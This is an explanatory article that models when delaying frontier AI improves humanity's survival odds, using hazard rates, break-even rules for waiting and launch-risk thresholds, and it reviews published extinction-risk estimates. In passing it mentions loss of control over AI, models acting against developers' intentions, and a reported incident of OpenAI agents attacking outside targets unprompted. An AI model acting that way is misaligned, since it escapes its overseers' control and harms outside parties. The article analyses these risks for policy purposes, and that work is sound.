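# Whether Delaying Frontier AI Is Justified if Catastrophic Risk Is High Only for a Limited Period

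## Hazard rates, the time of perils, and what a delay would change

Many people who study threats to human survival think the danger is unusually high now but will later fall. They count artificial intelligence among the main dangers and think humanity can expect a very long future if it survives this period. Some of them conclude that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the research that produces stronger ones, should arrive more slowly. This doesn't follow from their view alone, because a delay could make the dangerous period safer, but it could also lengthen the period or postpone it without reducing the danger. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models to work out which of these happens under which assumptions.

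In most of these models, the event to be avoided is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some models use a narrower event, such as the economist Li Gan's, which considers an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A probability from one model therefore does not always apply to another.

### Hazard and survival

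The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, usually written H. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of twelve months at a hazard of 1 percent each, which add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The chance that the catastrophe happens during those months is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

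The probability of surviving a period with cumulative hazard H is e^(−H). Cumulative hazards add, so survival probabilities multiply. Two years with a cumulative hazard of 0.12 each give H = 0.24 and a probability of catastrophe of about 21 percent. On a graph of the hazard rate against time, H is the area under the curve.

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity's chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, makes that area infinite. At a steady 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Humanity therefore has a realistic chance of lasting millions of years only if the hazard rate eventually falls a long way and stays low.

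### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave that belief its name. In *Pale Blue Dot*, his 1994 book on the human future in space, he imagined many civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some restrain themselves and get through this "time of perils", and the rest perish. Sagan put his hope in settling other worlds, because a species that lives on several can survive the loss of one.

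The moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed nearly everyone, because it would also prevent all the history that could have followed. In later work he described the next few centuries as the most dangerous humanity would face.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) had about a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and engineered pandemics about 3 percent. Spread evenly over a hundred years, his AI estimate is a hazard rate of roughly 0.1 percent a year.

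The resulting hazard curve has three phases. It is low and nearly flat for most of human history, then climbs as people learn to make nuclear weapons, engineer viruses and build AI. After some decades or centuries, it drops to a level low enough to allow a very long future. The time of perils is the period of high hazard in the middle. The hazard that remains afterward is called the post-peril hazard, written s per year. If s is constant, the expected length of the future after the time of perils is 1/s years, so an s of one in a million gives an average of a million years. The case for delay also depends on the background hazard, written b per year, which comes from everything else that could go wrong while advanced AI is held back.

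Nobody knows how the hazard rate will change over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, assumes for ease of analysis that the time of perils begins abruptly on a set date, but acknowledges that the risk could rise gradually. The date matters only moderately in its model. If the perils begin in fifteen years rather than next year, the peril rate above which faster science is no longer worthwhile is about 17 percent higher.

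The final drop is the most doubtful part. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who think there are good reasons to believe in a time of perils, say its proponents have defended it surprisingly little, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised it at length. In the version that Rethink Priorities found influential among people worried about AI, aligned AI lowers the hazard by removing the threat from misaligned AI, dealing with the other threats, and helping civilisation spread beyond the Earth. Rethink Priorities split this story into 18 premises, all controversial to some degree, and thought it reasonable to have low credence in the whole. It also mentioned ways out that do not need AI, such as space settlement. The difference matters because, if aligned AI is what ends the time of perils, delaying AI postpones that end as well as the danger from AI.

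### State hazard and step hazard

Technology can be dangerous in two ways, which Nick Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence* (2014), and a delay affects them differently. State hazard accumulates over the time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are the usual example. Every year in which they exist brings some chance of a war that uses them, so twenty such years are about twice as dangerous as ten. Step hazard comes from advancing to a new level, such as by first running an AI system whose effects are unknown and immediate. A delay reduces this hazard only if people use the time to prepare. Bostrom called the two kinds state risks and step risks; Ord, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, calls the second kind transition risk.

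A single AI system can pose both step hazard and state hazard. Training a stronger model creates step hazard because nobody yet knows the model's properties. Using it creates state hazard because each month brings new chances for the model to act against its developers' intentions, or for someone to obtain and misuse it.

### Four things called delay

People who argue about delaying AI often have different policies in mind. One is slower research, which spreads the same capability gains over more months. As Gan observes, this adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it is worthwhile only if what safety researchers learn in the added time outweighs the added hazard.

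The hazard curve depends on when a given capability arrives, and the length of the wait that a rule imposes is also a poor guide to how much it delays that date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a markedly stronger model to help build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. On the same modelling, a six-week hold on one large training run, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or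 three days, a figure that Lifland suspects is slightly too low.

A fixed pause stops AI from advancing for a set time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During a pause there is no step hazard because nobody takes a step, but the systems already in use continue to produce state hazard. Much depends on how companies use the computing power that the pause frees. Gan distinguishes a pause in which all of it goes to serving customers from one in which the share previously used to make models stronger goes to safety research. The first kind produces no new safety knowledge from dedicated research.

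Delaying deployment is different because the developer has already trained the model. If the danger lies in training, the dangerous step has already been taken, and holding the model back avoids only the state hazard of its use, or less if the company uses it internally. If the danger lies in the launch, waiting gives researchers time to repair the system that would cause the harm. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a line of work on this decision that weighs the safety gained by waiting against the hazard of waiting.

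The last option is a permanent halt, which avoids every later step but fixes technology at its present level. If the hazard at that level is above zero, it never goes away, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the chance of surviving forever under permanent stagnation is zero. Few proposals go that far. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until certain conditions were met. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The ban would be a pause of unknown length, and would work like a permanent halt only if the conditions could never be met.

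### What a delay has to change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier AI opens a time of perils that lasts fifty years at a hazard of 1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, and the chance of surviving is 61 percent. If a delay postpones the start by ten years and changes nothing else, humanity faces the same cumulative hazard of 0.5, plus ten years of background hazard b. With b at 0.1 percent a year, the total is 0.51, and the chance of surviving drops to 60 percent. People alive now might gain some years of life if a catastrophe comes later, which is a real benefit, but humanity's long-run chances are slightly worse.

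The delay raises the chance of survival only if it changes the dangerous period itself. It could shorten the period, for example if defences were ready sooner after the danger begins. Cutting it from fifty years to forty would bring the chance of survival to 66 percent, even after counting the risk during the wait. The delay could also make the period less dangerous, if researchers used the ten years to learn how to keep AI systems under control. Halving the hazard rate would bring the chance to 77 percent. Or it could let humanity avoid the period altogether, for instance by finding a safer way to build the technology, leaving only the background hazard of the wait.

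The same ten-year delay can also lower the chance of survival. Suppose the time of perils has already begun, the 1 percent annual risk comes from other technologies, and aligned AI would end the dangerous period. The delay then extends that period from fifty years to sixty, and the chance of surviving it falls from 61 to 55 percent.

Any proposed delay should therefore be judged by whether it removes more of the hazard humanity faces before reaching safety than the waiting adds.

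### Why the question is live in 2026

For years, mostly philosophers and a few economists discussed this question. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy carries 1,171 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers report that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

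They do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. This helps explain how people with quite different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government joins in. OpenAI's response placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

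In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower improvement in capabilities now and suggested that even an extra year or two, if spent on safety work, could greatly reduce the risk. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments worldwide. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting.

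Amodei's language closely resembles Sagan's. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him describing a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage" for the species. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, he says developers should slow down but not stop during the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland replied a day later that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. His group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without a deal.

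## The break-even rule for one more year of waiting

Suppose humanity can enter a dangerous period now or wait T years first. To have a long future, it must survive the wait and then the period itself. The wait has a background hazard of b per year. The dangerous period has a cumulative hazard of H(T), which depends on T because people may use the time to make the period safer. The probability of surviving both is

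S(T) = e^(−bT) × e^(−H(T)) = e^(−bT − H(T))

One more year of waiting adds b to the hazard humanity must get through and changes the later hazard from H(T) to H(T + 1). The chance of survival rises if the total falls, which happens when

H(T) − H(T + 1) > b

Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as it reduces the cumulative hazard of the dangerous period, H(T), by more than the hazard the year itself adds, b. Waiting is worthwhile while −H′(T) > b and breaks even when the two sides are equal.

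The rule depends on how fast H falls, and the size of H matters only if it affects that rate. A 90 percent chance of catastrophe during the risky period is no reason to wait if the chance will still be 90 percent next year. Events after the period don't affect the comparison either, provided humanity's later prospects are the same whether it reaches safety in 2060 or 2070.

The term b should include every threat that operates during the added year. If the delay is a pause on new models, this includes the state hazard of the models already in use. But the risk of a nuclear war during the dangerous period belongs in H, because humanity has to get through that period with or without a delay.

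### A worked example

A dangerous period of 20 years at a hazard of 2 percent a year has a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.4, and the chance of surviving it is 67 percent. If b is 0.1 percent, a year of waiting breaks even when it lowers H by 0.001. It could do this by shortening the period by 18 days or by lowering the annual hazard from 2 percent to 1.995 percent. If b is 1 percent, the year has to shorten the period by six months or lower the annual hazard to 1.95 percent.

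These requirements are easier to compare as fractions. Let k be the safety productivity, the fraction of the later cumulative hazard H that a year of waiting removes. The first year then removes kH, so waiting breaks even when k = b/H. With H at 0.4, the break-even k is 0.25 percent when b is 0.1 percent, and 2.5 percent when b is 1 percent.

Now suppose that k is 5 percent. The first year of waiting lowers H from 0.4 to 0.38, which is 20 times what the year costs at the lower value of b and twice what it costs at the higher one. The next year removes 5 percent of a smaller number, and the gain keeps shrinking until it equals b. After T years the remaining hazard is H₀e^(−kT), where H₀ is the hazard with no delay, and setting the yearly gain equal to b gives the best delay:

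T* = (1/k) × ln(kH₀/b)

The break-even delay is about 60 years if b is 0.1 percent and about 14 years if b is 1 percent. Waiting that long raises the chance of survival from 67 percent to 92 percent in the first case, but only to 71 percent in the second.

A delay can be longer than the best one and still be better than no delay, so showing that it beats no delay doesn't justify its length. With b at 1 percent, humanity would have to wait about 32 years to lose everything it gained in the first 14. With b at 0.1 percent, it would have to wait about 400 years. The 60-year figure assumes that research keeps removing 5 percent of the remaining hazard every year for that long.

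Small increases in b shorten the best delay a lot. Suppose the AI systems already in use add a hazard of 0.1 percent a month, and research during the pause does not lower it. Then b rises from 0.1 percent to 1.3 percent a year, and the best delay falls from 60 years to less than nine.

If k is zero, no delay is worthwhile at any positive b, because each year adds its own hazard and H stays at 0.4.

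### When waiting might avoid the period altogether

A year of waiting might also do nothing most of the time and occasionally remove the danger completely. Let q be the chance that a one-year delay lets humanity avoid the whole period. If it doesn't, the period arrives a year later and is as dangerous as before. The chance of survival with the delay is

e^(−b) × [q + (1 − q)e^(−H)]

and without it the chance is e^(−H). Setting the two equal gives the break-even value of q:

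q = (e^b − 1)/(e^H − 1)

With H at 0.4, the break-even chance of avoiding the whole period is about 0.2 percent when b is 0.1 percent, and about 2 percent when b is 1 percent. Both are slightly lower than the matching values of k, because a 2 percent chance of avoiding the whole period raises the chance of survival more than a guaranteed 2 percent cut in H does. Anyone unsure what a delay would achieve should therefore average the survival probabilities, not the cumulative hazards.

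When the period is more dangerous, a smaller chance of escaping it is enough to justify another year of waiting. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during full-speed development, which corresponds to an H of 1.39. The break-even values of q would then be about 0.03 percent and 0.3 percent.

Good estimates of q are hard to find, but a model of a different danger contains one. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, studies a time of perils that begins when small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses. A one-year pause in science delays the start of the perils by a year. Clancy also assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, and in his model such a change ends the perils. The pause doesn't affect that chance, so humanity has a 2 percent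 chance of skipping the biological perils during the year it waits.

Clancy's condition for faster science uses the same 2 percent annual chance that the perils end. At that rate they last 50 years on average, so starting them a year earlier makes them about one-fiftieth longer. A programme that speeds science up by a year must cut the annual extinction risk by about 2 percent to keep the total risk from rising. Clancy assumes a cut of 0.26 percent, his estimate of how much a year of science reduces ordinary death rates. That is about one-eighth of the cut needed, so faster science fails this test, although Clancy also counts its benefits to health and income.

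In the example above, a q of 2 percent would easily justify waiting at the lower value of b and would roughly break even at the higher one. But Clancy's 2 percent doesn't apply to a delay of AI. It combines a 1.6 percent chance of AI that transforms society, a 0.3 percent chance of a major economic break and a 0.08 percent chance of extinction from other causes. Delaying AI postpones the first, and extinction doesn't count as escaping the danger. That leaves 0.3 percent a year for economic breaks, and nothing in the model implies that such a break would make AI safe.

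### A single risky launch

The dangerous period may be very short. In 2021 Binder published a model in which humanity can launch a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, it removes all other threats and humanity reaches its full potential, but if it is unaligned, everyone dies. The launch risk p, which is the chance that the system is unaligned, falls as safety research advances, while the background hazard b continues until the launch.

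The chance of reaching the good outcome after waiting T years is e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)). This is the earlier formula with the whole dangerous period squeezed into one moment, so that H equals −ln(1 − p). Waiting pays while

−p′/(1 − p) > b

where −p′ is the amount by which the launch risk falls in a year. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to read. The yearly fall in launch risk has to exceed b × (1 − p), because a catastrophe during the wait costs humanity its future only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded. If the launch risk is 50 percent and b is 1 percent, a year of waiting costs half a percentage point.

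Suppose now that p falls at a constant rate k, so that it drops by kp each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile when kp = b(1 − p), and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = b/(b + k)

With b at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, the threshold is about 1 percent. At that launch risk, another year of research lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which equals the loss from waiting. If b is 1 percent, the threshold rises to about 9 percent.

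The length of the wait depends on the starting value of p. If a system has a launch risk of 20 percent, its launch should be delayed about 30 years if b is 0.1 percent, and about 8 years if b is 1 percent.

Faster research lowers the threshold, but it doesn't always lengthen the wait. With the same starting risk of 20 percent and a b of 0.1 percent, the best wait is 9 years if k is 50 percent, because research soon makes the launch safe. If k is 1 percent, the best wait is 79 years. But if k is only 0.1 percent, the threshold is 50 percent and humanity should launch at once, since it would gain too little by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds the same pattern, with the longest waits at intermediate rates of progress.

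In Binder's model, launching a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone can be justified when research is slow, because the model assumes that b never falls unless someone launches. A constant hazard destroys humanity sooner or later, so any chance of escape is better than waiting forever. The argument fails if humanity has another way out of the time of perils. Suppose b stays at 0.1 percent a year for a century and then drops almost to zero without AI. Humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving without a launch, so accepting a 20 percent launch risk would be a mistake.

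The condition also compares launching now only with launching one year later. Suppose the launch risk stays at 10 percent for ten years while researchers build their tools, then drops to 2 percent. With b at 0.1 percent, each of the first nine years of waiting fails the test on its own. Yet waiting the full ten years raises the chance of success from 90 to 97 percent. Anyone who expects progress to come in jumps therefore has to compare delays of several years.

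### Actors who fear for their own survival

Binder's b is the hazard to all of humanity, but the people who decide when to launch may care more about their own survival or that of their country. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher chance of being destroyed than humanity does. If it estimates its own hazard at 1 percent a year and humanity's is 0.1 percent, it will launch at a risk of 9 percent, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk is 1 percent.

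Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger, because the technique might make a system safe enough for a frightened government to launch but still far too dangerous for everyone else.

Publishing a safety technique can raise the overall risk, but this seems to require a second developer. A frightened government with no rivals would launch once its own research had cut the risk to 9 percent, so a published technique would only let it launch sooner, at the same risk or lower. The result can be different if there is also a careful developer who is five years from launching at a risk of 1 percent. The government's system has a risk of 20 percent, which would take about eight years to fall to 9 percent, so the careful developer would launch first. But if a published technique cuts the government's risk to 8 percent, the government launches at once and everyone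 faces a risk of 8 percent instead of about 1 percent.

### If some hazard remains afterward

Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all danger. If a post-peril hazard of s per year remains forever, the chance of surviving forever is zero whatever humanity does, so a model has to aim at something else. Bostrom's paper maximises expected years of survival. He applies it to the lives of individual people, but the same mathematics works for humanity as a whole:

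E(T) = (1 − e^(−bT))/b + e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)) × (1/s)

The first part is the expected number of years before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/s years that humanity can then expect. Suppose people wait one more year. They gain that year, and they gain kp/s expected years because the launch is safer. In exchange, they accept a chance b of losing a future worth (1 − p)/s years. Setting the gains equal to the loss and multiplying by s gives s + kp = b(1 − p), and therefore

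p* = (b − s)/(b + k)

The numerator, b − s, is how much a successful launch reduces the yearly hazard. The smaller this reduction, the less risk is worth taking to get it. The denominator is the sum of k, the rate at which the launch risk falls, and b, the rate at which humanity may lose the chance to launch at all. These two rates determine how valuable it is to wait for a safer launch.

With b at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, an s of 0.05 percent lowers the threshold from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while an s of one in a million leaves it just under 1 percent. If s equals b, the threshold is zero. Any launch risk is then too much, because even a perfectly safe launch would leave humanity facing the same hazard. If s is greater than b, the threshold is negative, so humanity should not launch even a system with no launch risk, because life afterward would be more dangerous than waiting.

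The threshold can't go above b/(b + k), however large the benefits of success. Bostrom derives the same kind of limit when he lets the quality of life after a launch grow without bound. A more valuable future makes dying while waiting worse, but it makes a failed launch worse by the same proportion.

Being able to wait greatly reduces the launch risk worth accepting. Bostrom also considers a choice between launching now and never launching. If quality of life stays the same, launching is then better whenever p is below 1 − s/b, which is also what the timing formula gives when k is zero. With b at 0.1 percent and s at 0.001 percent, humanity should accept a launch risk of up to 99 percent in that case. If it can wait while the risk falls by 10 percent a year, it should accept only about 1 percent. So showing that a large gamble on superintelligence is better than giving it up forever doesn't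 show that anyone should take the gamble today.

If the aim is to maximize expected years, doubts about the time of perils lower the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a successful launch lowers the hazard to one in a million a year, and a 50 percent chance that it leaves it at 0.1 percent. The expected future after success is then about 500,000 years, almost all of it from the first possibility. The formula uses the average of 1/s, so the threshold stays close to 1 percent. To lower it substantially, one has to be nearly certain that the hazard won't fall, or give the longest possible futures less weight.

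The table below gives each threshold for two values of b. The launch rows assume that k is 10 percent.

| Situation | Waiting pays while | b = 0.1% a year | b = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous period with H = 0.4; each year of delay removes a fraction k of H | k > b/H | k above 0.25% | k above 2.5% |
| The same period, with k = 5% | T < ln(kH₀/b)/k | T below about 60 years | T below about 14 years |
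| Dangerous period with H = 0.4; a one-year delay avoids it with probability q | q > (e^b − 1)/(e^H − 1) | q above about 0.2% | q above about 2% |
| Single launch, no hazard afterward | p > b/(b + k) | p above about 1% | p above about 9% |
| Single launch, post-peril hazard half of b | p > (b − s)/(b + k) | p above about 0.5% | p above about 4.5% |
| Post-peril hazard equal to b or higher | always, if p is above zero | no acceptable p | no acceptable p |

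### Comparing the size of the risks

A simpler rule compares the existential risk from AI with the sum of other existential risks. According to the abstract of McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence will tend to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is relatively high, and raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. In his calculation, slow-building dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percent a year. He concludes that waiting is worthwhile if these are the only other dangers, because each year of delay would then remove more risk than it adds.

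He also compares the AI risk with the risk from other technologies, such as engineered viruses. Adding up Toby Ord's estimates, he puts those other risks at about 8 percent for this century, compared with Ord's 10 percent for AI. If the 8 percent is spread evenly over the century, a year of waiting adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk. If a year of research really takes a whole percentage point off the AI risk, it removes at least twelve times as much risk as the wait adds, so the case for delay is much stronger than it looks from the two totals alone.

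*Differential technological development*, an early analysis by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, can be used to test the rule in both directions. It starts from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median estimate was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. The model assumes that safe AI would bring these other risks close to zero.

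AI is the much smaller risk here, so the size rule favours speed. Whether that is right depends on how quickly research reduces the AI risk. Open Philanthropy considers a case in which 20 more years of work would halve that risk, from 5 to 2.5 percent. That is 0.125 percentage points a year, less than the 0.16 points of other risk that each year of delay adds, so faster AI lowers the total risk. But if researchers could halve the AI risk in ten years, each year of delay would remove 0.25 points and waiting would be better, even though the sizes of the two risks are the same in both cases.

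Delay can raise the total risk even when AI is by far the largest danger. In the same model, if AI is three times as dangerous as all other threats together, a year of delay must remove about 0.39 percent of the AI risk to break even, so research that removed only 0.2 percent a year would not be enough.

The size of the AI risk relative to the other risks still helps determine how productive research has to be. When the AI risk equals the sum of the others, Open Philanthropy's break-even figure is a 1.18 percent reduction in the AI risk per year, or one part in 85. When the AI risk is only a tenth of that sum, the figure is 11.8 percent. Comparing sizes therefore gives the right answer only if removing the AI risk would take researchers about as long as the other risks take to build up. McAleese guesses that solving alignment would take about 50 years, half the century over which he counts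 the other risks.

He also writes that humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much hazard from the slow-building dangers. At 0.003 percent a year, the delay would add about 3 percent. But if alignment takes 50 years to solve, the other 950 years add nearly all of that hazard without reducing the risk from superintelligence.

Another difficulty, which Open Philanthropy acknowledges, is that these calculations spread the hazard evenly over time, while much of the hazard from new technologies probably comes when they arrive. Suppose a technology with a cumulative hazard of 0.03 is due in 2045, and aligned AI could prevent the danger if it came first. Delaying AI from 2044 to 2046 would then add the whole 0.03, and the two years would have to make AI safer by more than that. Delaying it from 2034 to 2036 would add none of it, and neither would a delay from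 2050 to 2052, because humanity would already have faced the danger. The b in the break-even rule therefore has to be the hazard of the particular years that the delay adds, since an average over the century can be far too high for some years and far too low for others.

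## Published estimates of the hazard rates

The break-even rule needs two numbers: b, the hazard that a year of waiting adds, and H, the cumulative hazard of the dangerous period that follows. Nobody can measure either directly. Most published estimates give the probability of a catastrophe over several decades or a century, so one has to convert them. If P is the probability over n years and the hazard stays constant, then

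annual hazard = −ln(1 − P)/n

A 10 percent chance over a century is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of −ln(0.9)/100, or 0.105 percent a year. When the probability is small, dividing it by the number of years gives nearly the same answer.

### Natural extinction

The strongest evidence concerns the smallest part of b, the rate of natural extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) bound this rate using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a constant rate of 1 in 87,000 a year (0.0011 percent), a species would have only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long. At 1 in 14,000 a year (0.007 percent), the chance would be about one in a million. They therefore consider a rate above 1 in 87,000 unlikely and a rate above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible.

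The figure other authors usually quote, 1 in 870,000 or about 0.0001 percent a year, comes from applying the 10 percent test to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old. It is less secure than it looks, because the 10 percent is the chance of such a long record if the rate were that high, not the chance that the rate is that high. Using the longer record also means counting the survival of the genus as the survival of humanity, although most species of *Homo* have died out.

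These bounds could be biased because only the descendants of survivors can estimate the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by assuming that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language, before they could study their own past. If that step happens at random, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, even if the step is very unlikely in any given year. With a high extinction rate, the few lineages that took the step would usually have done so early, and would therefore observe a short history. The bias becomes severe only if taking the step early is almost impossible, which they find implausible.

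The bounds cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were not. For example, travel can spread a natural disease further. Even so, natural disease would pose an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as before, or at least 870 times on the tightest bound.

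At a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, natural extinction adds a risk of about 0.01 percent over a century of waiting, so it is almost irrelevant to a decision about AI.

### Wars, pandemics and other human-made threats

Economists often use a much higher figure, 0.1 percent a year. It comes from Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, which discounted the welfare of future people at that rate to allow for the chance that they would never exist. Over a century it amounts to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates omits it because Stern had not meant it as an estimate.

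Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* give nearly the same rate by a different method. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 for a group of risks that includes nanotechnology. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. Natural threats add almost nothing. Converting each figure to a cumulative hazard and adding them up gives 0.091 over the century, or 0.09 percent a year. Removing his 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 gives 0.08 percent a year, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

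More than 95 percent of that hazard comes from engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and the mixed group, so familiar threats such as nuclear war matter much less. Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk of nuclear war had risen since the book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. Even if the nuclear figure tripled, b would rise only from about 0.091 to 0.093 percent a year. A new biological danger could change b more. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that in 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, because human, animal and plant immune systems might not stop the bacteria.

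Ord also assumed that humanity would respond to these dangers. He thought the total risk would be about twice as high if everyone carried on as usual, so his b depends partly on what people do during the wait.

Panels of forecasters provide a check on one author's judgement. Participants in the 2008 conference survey that Open Philanthropy used gave median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 1 percent from nuclear war and 2 percent from the largest engineered pandemic. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) debated their estimates over several months. The table shows the median probabilities from both panels, with the annual hazards in brackets.

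| Source | Years covered | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | All causes except AI, annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey | 92 | 1% (0.011%) | 2% (0.022%) | 0.17% |
| Ord, 2020 | 100 | 0.1% (0.001%) | 3.3% (0.034%) | 0.08–0.09% |
| 2022 tournament, specialists | 78 | 0.55% (0.007%) | 1% (0.013%) | 0.04% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 78 | 0.074% (0.0009%) | 0.01% (0.0001%) | 0.008% |

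For the two panels, the last column is the total minus the AI hazard, which is only approximate because medians don't add up exactly. The 2008 total also includes weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which now attract less concern. Participants gave these weapons a 5 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI. In 2020, Ord gave nanotechnology and several other dangers a combined 2 percent.

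### Killing billions and ending the future

Only catastrophes that would end humanity's prospects count toward b, and many more could kill a large part of humanity than could do that. The superforecasters thought there was a 4 percent chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, about 54 times their estimate for extinction. The specialists put the chance at 8 percent, about 15 times their own estimate for extinction.

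Research on nuclear war supports a wide gap between the risk of catastrophe and the risk of extinction. One group of climate modellers estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another group expects less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly in either case, but expect it to badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

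The nuclear part of b is the annual chance of nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war ends humanity's prospects. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's lower estimate would mean a hazard of about 0.03 percent in 1962, more than 30 times Ord's annual figure for nuclear war. This result is proportional to the assumed one in a thousand.

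Estimates for nuclear war differ enormously, partly because they don't all describe the same loss. Aird lists an estimate of 0.005 percent per century, or 0.00005 percent a year, for the end of humanity or a collapse without recovery. He also lists David Denkenberger's estimate that the threat of nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by 0.29 percent a year, which is almost 6,000 times as much. Denkenberger included lasting damage from wars that leave survivors, and estimated its size from a survey of 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051 percent.

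A war that humanity survives could still raise H if it left weaker institutions, because the later period of AI development might then be more dangerous. A collapse from which humanity never recovered would belong in b even if some people survived. The panels' extinction figures are therefore too low for b as these models define it, though nobody knows by how much.

### The hazard from AI that already exists

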